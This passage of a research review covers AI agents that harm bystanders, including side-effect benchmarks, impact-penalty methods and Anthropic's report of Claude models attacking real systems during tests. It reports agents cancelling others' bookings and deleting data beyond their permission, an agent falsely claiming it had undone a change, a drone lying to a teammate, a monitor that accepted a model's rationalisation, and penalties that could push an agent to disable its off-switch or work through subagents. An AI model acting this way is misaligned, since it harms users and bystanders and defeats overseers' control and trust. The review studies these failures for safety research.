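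Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first told agents to prioritize the quality of their own work, the second told them to prioritize avoiding an overload, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced the overload but didn't eliminate it. Some agents kept their requests high even after seeing reports of the slowdown. The result for the first prompt is unsurprising, since agents were told to put their own work first. The result for the second is more worrying because agents overloaded the server even when avoiding an overload was their main goal.

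A second simulation shows why it matters which outcome counts as a failure. Three agents, A, B and C, share a processor that is cheap for 20 hours and then becomes too expensive for them. Each has a job with a 6-hour stage and a 4-hour stage. On finishing a stage, an agent can move one of the others to the front of the queue. A did this in four of six trials, always for C, and C often did the same for A. When the move was free, A and C tended to finish their jobs in exactly 20 hours while B finished nothing. Charging $80 for the move made this outcome less common.

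Huang and colleagues count this as harmful because A and C shut B out. But if the agents had taken turns, their first stages would have used 18 hours in total, and the remaining two hours would have been too short for any second stage. There is a strong case that the alliance was unfair to B, but it finished two jobs, and taking turns would have finished none.

### Avoided tasks and false reports

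Agents may also leave unattractive work to each other. In another of the simulations, three agents had five rounds to divide up the three steps of a project, knowing that it would fail if any step remained unclaimed. In the most unequal version, one step was worth 5 points and the other two were worth 1 point each, though all three took the same amount of time. All three runs of this version failed because agents kept putting off the 1-point steps, hoping another agent would take them.

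A pipeline is especially vulnerable when one agent controls what another knows. Huang and colleagues simulated two exploration drones, and only the first could see the map. The first drone told the second what each location was worth, let the second choose, and then chose from what was left. Its instructions put the team's score first and its own second. It reported 128 values, 72 of which were false.

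In one round, the first drone reported a location worth 2 points as worth 0, and one worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone chose the overrated location, and the first took the better one. The deception moved a point from the second drone to the first, but the team still earned 3 points, the same as with honest reports, so a score for the whole team would not have penalized it. Later in the same run, however, the first drone reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which would have cost the team points if the second drone had gone there.

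### Code that people still have to review

The next step in a pipeline may be a person. Software developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they join the main code. AI tools help developers write pull requests much faster, so a team that measures only finished requests could raise its count while giving reviewers more work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 46 percent increase to each developer's use of AI. The rest includes the effects of company-wide changes.

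The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table applies the company's review rates to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and to the equivalent 310 a year later.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
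| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Comments grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. Human reviewers approved most of the extra code without comment or didn't review it. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, which replaced part of the human work. Reviewers' hours may therefore not have doubled, but the study didn't measure them.

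The company may instead have accepted a greater risk of missing faults, though the available evidence doesn't show this. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. With three times as many pull requests, developers reversed about three times as many changes, but the company also got far more features and fixes. Developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem, so the share of reversals could miss slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair.

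Other evidence on reviewers is mixed too. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers blamed AI-written code for heavier review work, fatigue, and shallow or skipped reviews, but they also said AI made reviewing faster and better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

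Much of the extra code may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180 percent, but projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

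Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard formula with that elasticity and equal weights, output is

(½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is AI effort and h is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising a to 2.8 while h stays at 1 increases output by only 24 percent, and even unlimited AI effort could not increase it by more than 26 percent.

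A bottleneck limits what the faster step can achieve, but it burdens the people at the slower step only if they have to work harder or do their work less well. This happened at He and colleagues' company, where reviewers had more code to review and gave much of it less attention. The GitHub figures don't show whether it happened more widely. Some of the unreleased code may be waiting for a reviewer, and some may be experiments that developers never meant to release, which take no reviewer time.

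## AI agents that finish the task and damage what lies around it

A test of an AI agent's work usually covers only what the user asked for. Suppose a user tells an agent to free 5 GB of disk space, and the test measures free space. The agent passes whether it deletes old log files or the only copy of a colleague's photographs. Like maintenance hours in the workshop example, the photographs matter but don't count toward the score.

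To detect such damage, researchers need to define what the agent may change as well as what counts as success. They can then record every change the agent makes and look for any it wasn't permitted to make.

### Changes the user didn't authorize

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It defines collateral damage as what remains of

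the changes the agent made

after removing the changes the user authorized and a few routine ones, such as marking an email as read when replying to it. A program replays the agent's changes from the original state and compares each one with the authorized set, so neither a person nor another AI model has to judge the result.

In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. The ticket system contains an open ticket about the same fault. The user has authorized one reply to the client, but four of the 11 models tested also added a comment to the ticket. Those runs counted as both successes and collateral damage. This definition of collateral damage is strict, since some users would welcome the comment.

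Each model attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2 percent. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent also caused collateral damage.

That last figure depends heavily on 45 ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change it makes before asking counts as collateral damage. These tasks have no goal that an agent could fail to meet, so every run on them counts as a success. The ambiguous tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs that combined success with collateral damage. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

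### Linked records

Collateral damage was about twice as common when the task involved linked records, such as a recurring series of meetings, or related records in different tools. The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the last is calculated from its published rates and task counts.

| How the records relate | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
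| Linked to each other | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Spread across tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Within reach of outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Mostly independent | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

This fits the idea that harm spreads through the connections between parts of a system, but the whole difference comes from ambiguous requests. When the request was clear, agents working with linked records did no more collateral damage than other agents. Linked records may make several actions look like part of the same job, so that an agent picks one instead of asking.

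The result shows only an association, because the task groups also differ in other ways. All 45 ambiguous tasks come from 11 templates, so a few unusual scenarios could produce much of the gap.

SABench also measures whether changes were authorized, not whether they did harm. Only 7.6 percent of runs included an unauthorized change that someone outside the workspace could see. Three volunteers judged 106 of the agents' possible changes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the other 28, which shows that people can reasonably disagree about what a request permits.

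Even so, the measure shows differences between models that success rates miss. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused collateral damage in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

The researchers also told three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. On a harder subset of 115 tasks, the instruction cut collateral damage by 52 to 71 percent, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so a real user could help the agents meet some of the missed goals by answering, though this would take the user's time.

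### Taking a resource from another task

Some AI agents finish their task by stopping someone else's. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 268 cases in which an existing task or booking already occupies something the agent needs, such as memory, disk space or a meeting room. In one case, a user asked for an eight-seat room for a client meeting, but the only suitable room was already booked for a recurring team meeting. The agent cancelled the team meeting, booked the room and reported only that it had made the booking and sent the invitations.

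Across 17 models, the agent finished its task but broke the existing one in 44.5 percent of runs. In 31.9 percent of those runs, the agent's final message didn't mention the conflict or what the agent had done about it. The user would then have no reason to warn the people who had lost their room.

Every case was designed to contain a conflict, and the agents had enough access to stop other tasks without anyone's approval. The 44.5 percent figure is therefore evidence of what agents do when they meet a conflict, not of how often they meet one. Telling the agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it.

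Taking the resource isn't always wrong. An urgent client meeting might matter more than a routine team meeting, in which case m in the report's first model would be below 1. But the agent couldn't have known this without asking, and the team had no chance to object.

### Harmful success on coding tasks

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but causes harm the user didn't intend. In the paper's main example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to the end of another and renumbers the lines. Rerunning the script must not add the same contents again.

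One agent had to write a script that copied material from a source file into a merged file without adding it again on a second run. Its script emptied the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, and a second run added nothing, but the user lost the source file's contents. A safer script could check whether the merged file already contains the material. The task test examined only the merged file, and a separate harm test examined the source file.

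The benchmark has 150 tasks, each with its own task test and a test for one particular harm.

| Agent | Solved | Solved without the designated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had already led other agents to do harm, so these figures are not rates of harm in ordinary use. They started with 200 ordinary shell-script tasks. A language model slightly changed the wording to leave something vague or give the agent more freedom, and wrote a test for a harm that might result. They kept the altered task only if an earlier agent solved it and caused that harm. Otherwise the language model tried again, up to five times in all. This produced 1,046 candidates. The two language models that had written the altered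 tasks also rated them, and the benchmark contains the 150 with the highest average ratings.

The four agents in the table were not used for this selection, and Chen and colleagues consider them stronger than the models that were. The results therefore show that many of the same requests still lead to harm when more capable agents carry them out.

Human reviewers checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 21 valid, meaning the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly. A few flawed tasks may therefore inflate the measured rate of harm. But each test checks for only one harm in the final state of the files, so it misses any other damage and any change the agent made and later reversed.

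### Stated limits and safer tools

An agent may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if the test states what the agent is allowed to touch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of requests that were identical except that one stated these limits. In one scenario, the agent has to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and an old-looking backup, which is the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent deletes the temporary files and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes the backup.

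Across 76 pairs, removing the statement raised the share of overeager runs from 0 to 17.1 percent for one model running in the coding tool Claude Code. It rose by 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points for two other models. In a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied in other ways, the effect on the first model was only 2.6 points, so a stated limit may matter much less in some tasks than in others.

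The software around the model made a bigger difference. In about 7,500 runs across the larger set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager 27.7 percent of the time in Claude Code but 1.1 percent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average across the three models tested in both tools. The researchers had disabled automatic permission checks, so the risk may be lower for people who leave them on.

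*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce such behavior by changing the agent's tools. Its benchmark of about 7,400 tasks covers 11 kinds of misbehavior, including editing unrelated files and failing to read the files a change depends on. One of the tools can edit only a single function, so an agent that uses it can't accidentally rewrite the rest of the file. In the full version of the method, a language model picks the tools and guidelines that suit each task.

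| Help given to the agent | Average misbehavior, smolagents | Average misbehavior, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules only | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| New tools only | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Tools and guidelines chosen for the task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The full version cut average misbehavior by 52 percent in smolagents and by 32 percent in OpenHands. Written rules alone did very little. In OpenHands, agents could still bypass the new tools because they had access to the ordinary file editor and command line.

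The average includes failures other than side effects, so it doesn't mean that side effects fell by half. In smolagents, the failure rate for reading the right files improved most, falling from 52.2 to 20.7 percent. Unrequested new files almost disappeared. But unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing extra software, rose from 6.5 to 7.4 percent. These tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and newer models may need less help.

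### Failures that users reported

User reports show that failures similar to those in researchers' benchmarks also damage real projects. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) filtered 16,586 GitHub issues about AI models and coding assistants and confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity.

In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. It chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated several other services. The setup appeared to work, and the developer only noticed the problem six months later, when a bill came to about $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The harm was shifted to a later time, as when a farmer exhausts the soil before a lease ends.

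The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction or limit, which agents did in 221 cases. They destroyed code, data or system files in 134 cases and got around access controls in 100, though one case can belong to several categories. In 86 cases, the agent said it had done something without evidence that it had. One developer told an agent not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely said it had undone the change.

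The study doesn't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so none of these numbers is a failure rate. The reports are better evidence of which harms occur than of how often they occur, because people are more likely to report serious damage than minor damage and can't report damage they haven't noticed. The reports may also leave out the exact instructions, which makes it hard to tell how much the agent misunderstood.

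### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models harmed outsiders while trying to complete a task. During cybersecurity tests, the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

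The outside organizations were neighbors in this report's sense, and the configuration error connected them to the tests. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real and had interpreted what they saw in ways that justified continuing, which it called biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing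 the task even when this could cause harm.

In one incident, the model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In another, the model stopped when it realized that the systems were real, although it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the test. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 stopped in reruns only when the evidence was unambiguous.

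Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the models' actions can be explained without any wish to harm outsiders. But these cases are more worrying than a robot knocking over a vase that its reward function leaves out. The models had evidence that their actions could affect real people, and they dismissed it through biased reasoning.

In a simulated version of the most serious case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

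Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently.

Better isolation would not prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Monitoring can fail too. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning caught the other incidents but missed the most serious one because they accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated.

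## Impact measures: penalizing an agent's wider effects

Each harm test in the coding benchmark checked for one kind of damage, which someone had to think of first. With an impact measure, nobody has to list the damage in advance. The agent maximizes

task reward − λ × d(x, b),

where x is the state of the world after the agent acts, b is the baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, d is a measure of how far x deviates from b, and λ (lambda) sets how much this penalty counts.

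Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a vase and an omelette to explain the appeal of a penalty. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase by taking a few extra seconds, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, whereas a penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase and still be smaller than the reward for the omelette.

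### The opening model with a penalty

In the opening model, a unit moves s points of expected loss to a neighbor, who loses m for each point. With m = 0.4, the ideal penalty is the value the neighbor loses, 0.4s. The unit then minimizes

10 − s + s²/20 + λ × 0.4s,

so it moves 10 − 4λ points, or none if λ is 2.5 or more.

| λ | Points moved | Neighbor's loss | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
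| 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 2.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At λ = 1, the penalty works like a Pigouvian tax, and the unit stops at the best point for both parties. Doubling λ cancels the whole gain. When λ is 2.5 or more, the two parties do worse than with no penalty, because the penalty also stops helpful transfers.

These figures depend on the penalty tracking the neighbor's loss. If d measures something that the transfer doesn't affect, the unit moves all 10 points at any λ. If d counts points moved instead of harm done, a penalty of 0.4 per point makes the unit move 6, whatever m is. The total is 5.8 when the hazard is harmless (m = 0) and 14.8 when m = 1.5, compared with best possible totals of 5 and 10.

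Lindner and colleagues describe a similar failure in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste. The system would choose a reaction that produces little waste, even if most of that waste were toxic and another reaction would release only harmless gases. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down when λ is high and still chooses the toxic reaction when it is lower.

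Even with a good measure, λ can be hard to set. A designer might start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works in the opening model because the amount the unit moves changes gradually with λ. But without the handling cost s²/20, the unit would move nothing at λ = 2.6 and everything at λ = 2.4. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ in steps can jump straight from an idle agent to a harmful one. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that designers may not notice when they have left the safe range, because the agent may know of long-term effects they can't foresee.

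### Measuring change by what remains possible

Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the agent could still do afterwards. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It equals γⁿ if the best route takes n steps, or the expected value of γⁿ if the outcome is uncertain. The discount factor γ is at most 1, so a lower γ gives distant states less weight. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty, called relative reachability, is

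d(x, b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, y) − R(x, y), 0),

where the sum runs over all N possible states y. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains don't offset losses.

Suppose a room has ten possible states, the agent can reach all of them from the baseline, and γ = 1. Pushing a box along a wall makes one state unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.1. Pushing it into a corner makes six unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.6. A simpler measure would penalize the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline. If the agent can't exactly undo either push, both get the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the corner.

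Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Let Qᵢ(x, a) be the most reward the agent could expect on goal i, counting later rewards slightly less, if it took action a in state x and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's score for an action is

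r(x, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(x, ∅),

where r(x, a) is the task reward and both sums run over the auxiliary goals. Suppose there are three goals, and the agent could earn 10, 10 and 20 on them after doing nothing, but 6, 10 and 24 after a certain action. The changes add up to 8, the divisor is 40, and the penalty is 0.2λ.

The measure counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. Disabling it makes the agent better able to achieve almost any goal.

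The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. Damage such as a broken machine interferes with many goals, so even a small random sample is likely to include some of them.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaced the penalty with a bonus for leaving the world in a state where the agent could complete a randomly chosen later task. This bonus alone would encourage the agent to take food away from a person, since a later task might involve the food. The paper therefore caps the agent's credit for a later task at what it would have had under the baseline. In a world without chance events, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

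### Early tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
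| Disabling an off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The two measures are closer than the table suggests. Relative reachability failed two tests because the version tested ignored gains in ability and used a different baseline. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five with their settings. Their method passed the off-switch test only with an accurate model of the gridworld, and a version that learned by trial and error failed.

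*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Turner and other colleagues later used attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal generated by a neural network, and that it worked well in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment.

These tests are far simpler than a real factory or office. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of possible states, which is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes existing impact measures as difficult to apply to advanced agents, because the measures require more complete observations than those agents have.

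### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of the 2018 gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while an agent crosses the room. With no penalty, the agent left the dish alone most of the time. With a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it took the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten the sushi, making every state that includes it unreachable.

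An inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would still eat the sushi in that case, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. When penalized with the discounted form of relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Without a penalty, it almost always left the vase off the belt.

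Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If an agent earns a reward by moving a vase, it is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing more. An agent could therefore shift harm to a later time without being penalized for it.

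The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once with the action and once without it, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing afterwards. But this can remove the incentive to prevent harm that the agent has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but not cancel the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

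For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend the original inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To stop the agent from undoing its task as well, the designer can keep rewarding it as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest letting the agent undo the steps it took toward its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of achieving it, such as the vase being rescued. The designer needs a causal map of the task to tell these apart. Lindner and colleagues don't have a solution for tasks without a clear end point.

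Doing nothing isn't always safe. A car crashes if its driver does nothing on a winding road, so a self-driving car with a stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A level controller has the same problem. If it stops moving its valve after a lasting rise in inflow, the tank eventually overflows, and most of the controller's possible effects on the next unit would look mild compared with that overflow.

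Some systems are so sensitive that any action changes them a great deal. Moving a hand might alter the weather months later. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict such effects would be heavily penalized for everything it did, and might do nothing. They favor Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. If moving a hand is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, the agent would then receive almost no penalty for moving it.

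### Agents that work through others

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent itself can do. Armstrong found a loophole, which Naiff and Goel summarize. An agent could create a second agent, or subagent, that the penalty doesn't cover. The subagent could become very powerful while the original agent's abilities, and so its penalty, barely changed. This works only if the original agent doesn't control the subagent once it starts to act and creating it doesn't lead to a large penalty, but Armstrong concluded that these conditions do little to limit the problem. An agent might get the same result by persuading a person to act for it.

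The loophole affects only measures that penalize gains in ability, but a measure that penalizes only losses lets the agent gain power directly. Naiff and Goel note that a powerful enough agent could do enormous damage while keeping all its own options open.

Another reply is to measure the world instead of the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested comparing billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, with their expected values. A change then counts the same whether the agent, a subagent or a person causes it. However, someone has to decide which features matter. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that slightly disturbs the Earth's orbit and so, over a billion years, displaces the planets. If the penalty depended on the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would barely increase it.

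An agent pipeline could have the loophole even if no agent plans to evade the penalty. If a manager agent has an impact penalty but its worker agents don't, the harm the workers do may not count against any agent.

The penalty also depends on the agent's own predictions. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent could reduce the penalty by changing its beliefs about the world instead of its behavior. In Anthropic's security tests, models continued their attacks because they had concluded that real systems were simulated. A penalty calculated from that conclusion would have been close to zero.

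### Counting what other agents can achieve

Measuring an agent's own options can also miss harm to a neighbor. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' gridworlds, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. An agent that walks off with the key keeps its own options, but the other agent can't finish. The researchers therefore add the other agent's results to the first agent's score, which at each step is

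α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the other agent's expected reward.

They call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The table shows the rewards after training with α₁ = 1.

| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. If the coefficient is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which shifts 8 points of loss from the second agent to the first and leaves the total unchanged.

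An agent that gives too much weight to other people's losses can waste resources. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her losses ten times the weight of its own spends 50 points on a fence, which also forces Bob to take a longer path. As with λ above 2.5 in the opening model, this makes the neighbor safer but the total worse.

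The designer also has to decide how to combine the interests of different people. The 2024 paper describes a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. If the robot maximizes the average student's welfare, it might accept a small risk to a student with a severe allergy. If it maximizes the welfare of whoever would be worst off, it would protect that student first. In a third version, the robot loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

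This approach fits the problem of shifted risk better than measures of the agent's own abilities, but it needs information that designers rarely have. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent knows what others might value and how likely each possibility is, but don't say how to find this out. People's rewards may also be on different scales. The other agents in their model follow fixed rules, so it leaves out Coase's point that a neighbor can sometimes avoid the damage more cheaply.

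*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes a later method that combines concern for others with a stepwise inaction baseline. The method penalizes side effects only when they make things worse.

### Small impacts that add up

A limit on each agent's impact doesn't limit the agents' joint impact. Suppose the damage to a river is the square of the number of factories discharging into it, divided by 100. One factory alone does 0.01 points of damage, which might be too little to matter, but 100 factories do 100 points. If each factory is penalized only for the damage it would do alone, the penalties add up to 1 point.

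An impact penalty can miss harm that agents cause together, even if it assumes that the others carry on as usual. Suppose three warehouse robots carry large shelves into a narrow corridor, and any two are enough to block it. If each robot's impact is measured as though it were alone, the impact is zero, because one robot doesn't block the corridor. If the other two are assumed to be there, the impact is still zero, because the corridor is blocked whether or not the third robot enters. Either way, none of the robots is penalized, even though people can't get through.

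*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), which Sandhya Saisubramanian co-wrote, listed side effects involving several agents as an open question. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) proposed a method for robots that cause harm only in combination. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates a penalty for the combined plans and divides it among the robots, giving larger shares to those that could have prevented more of the harm. The robots plan again with these individual penalties.

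For each robot, the monitor adds the largest possible joint penalty to the amount by which that robot alone could have reduced the actual joint penalty. It then divides the actual penalty among the robots in proportion to these sums. In the corridor, none of the three robots could have reduced the penalty alone, so their sums are equal. If the actual joint penalty is 6, each robot receives a penalty of 2 and has a reason to take another route.

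Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method with two real robots on delivery tasks, using a layout in which they couldn't avoid every side effect.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.3% |
| Difference reward, based on how much each robot could have reduced the harm | 38.9% |
| An adapted version of Alamdari and colleagues' method | 46.8% |
| Blame assignment | 10.3% |

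The considerate approach assumes that only one agent is learning, so the adapted version was not a fair test of it. In simulations with up to 100 robots, blame assignment also reduced side effects more than the alternatives, even when only half of the robots changed their plans.

The central monitor must already know which combinations of actions are harmful. The method also puts the task first, so robots may still cause a side effect if avoiding it would slow them down. And it assumes that one robot's actions don't affect another's task. Such effects are often the main problem in a refinery or a supply chain, but Rustagi and Saisubramanian left them to future work.

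### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Calculating how well an agent could achieve every auxiliary goal is impractical in an open-ended setting, so they use scores from any set of "overseers", such as smaller language models. The agent rates each possible action by its usefulness U and chooses the one with the highest value of

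U(x, a) − λ × Σ|qᵢ(x, a) − qᵢ(x, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action. An action incurs a large penalty if their scores for it differ greatly from their scores for the baseline.

The method also adjusts λ while the agent works. After each step,

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target),

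where the loss is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it didn't, the target is the share of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and η = 0.1, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the long-run rate near one in ten.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

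target + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

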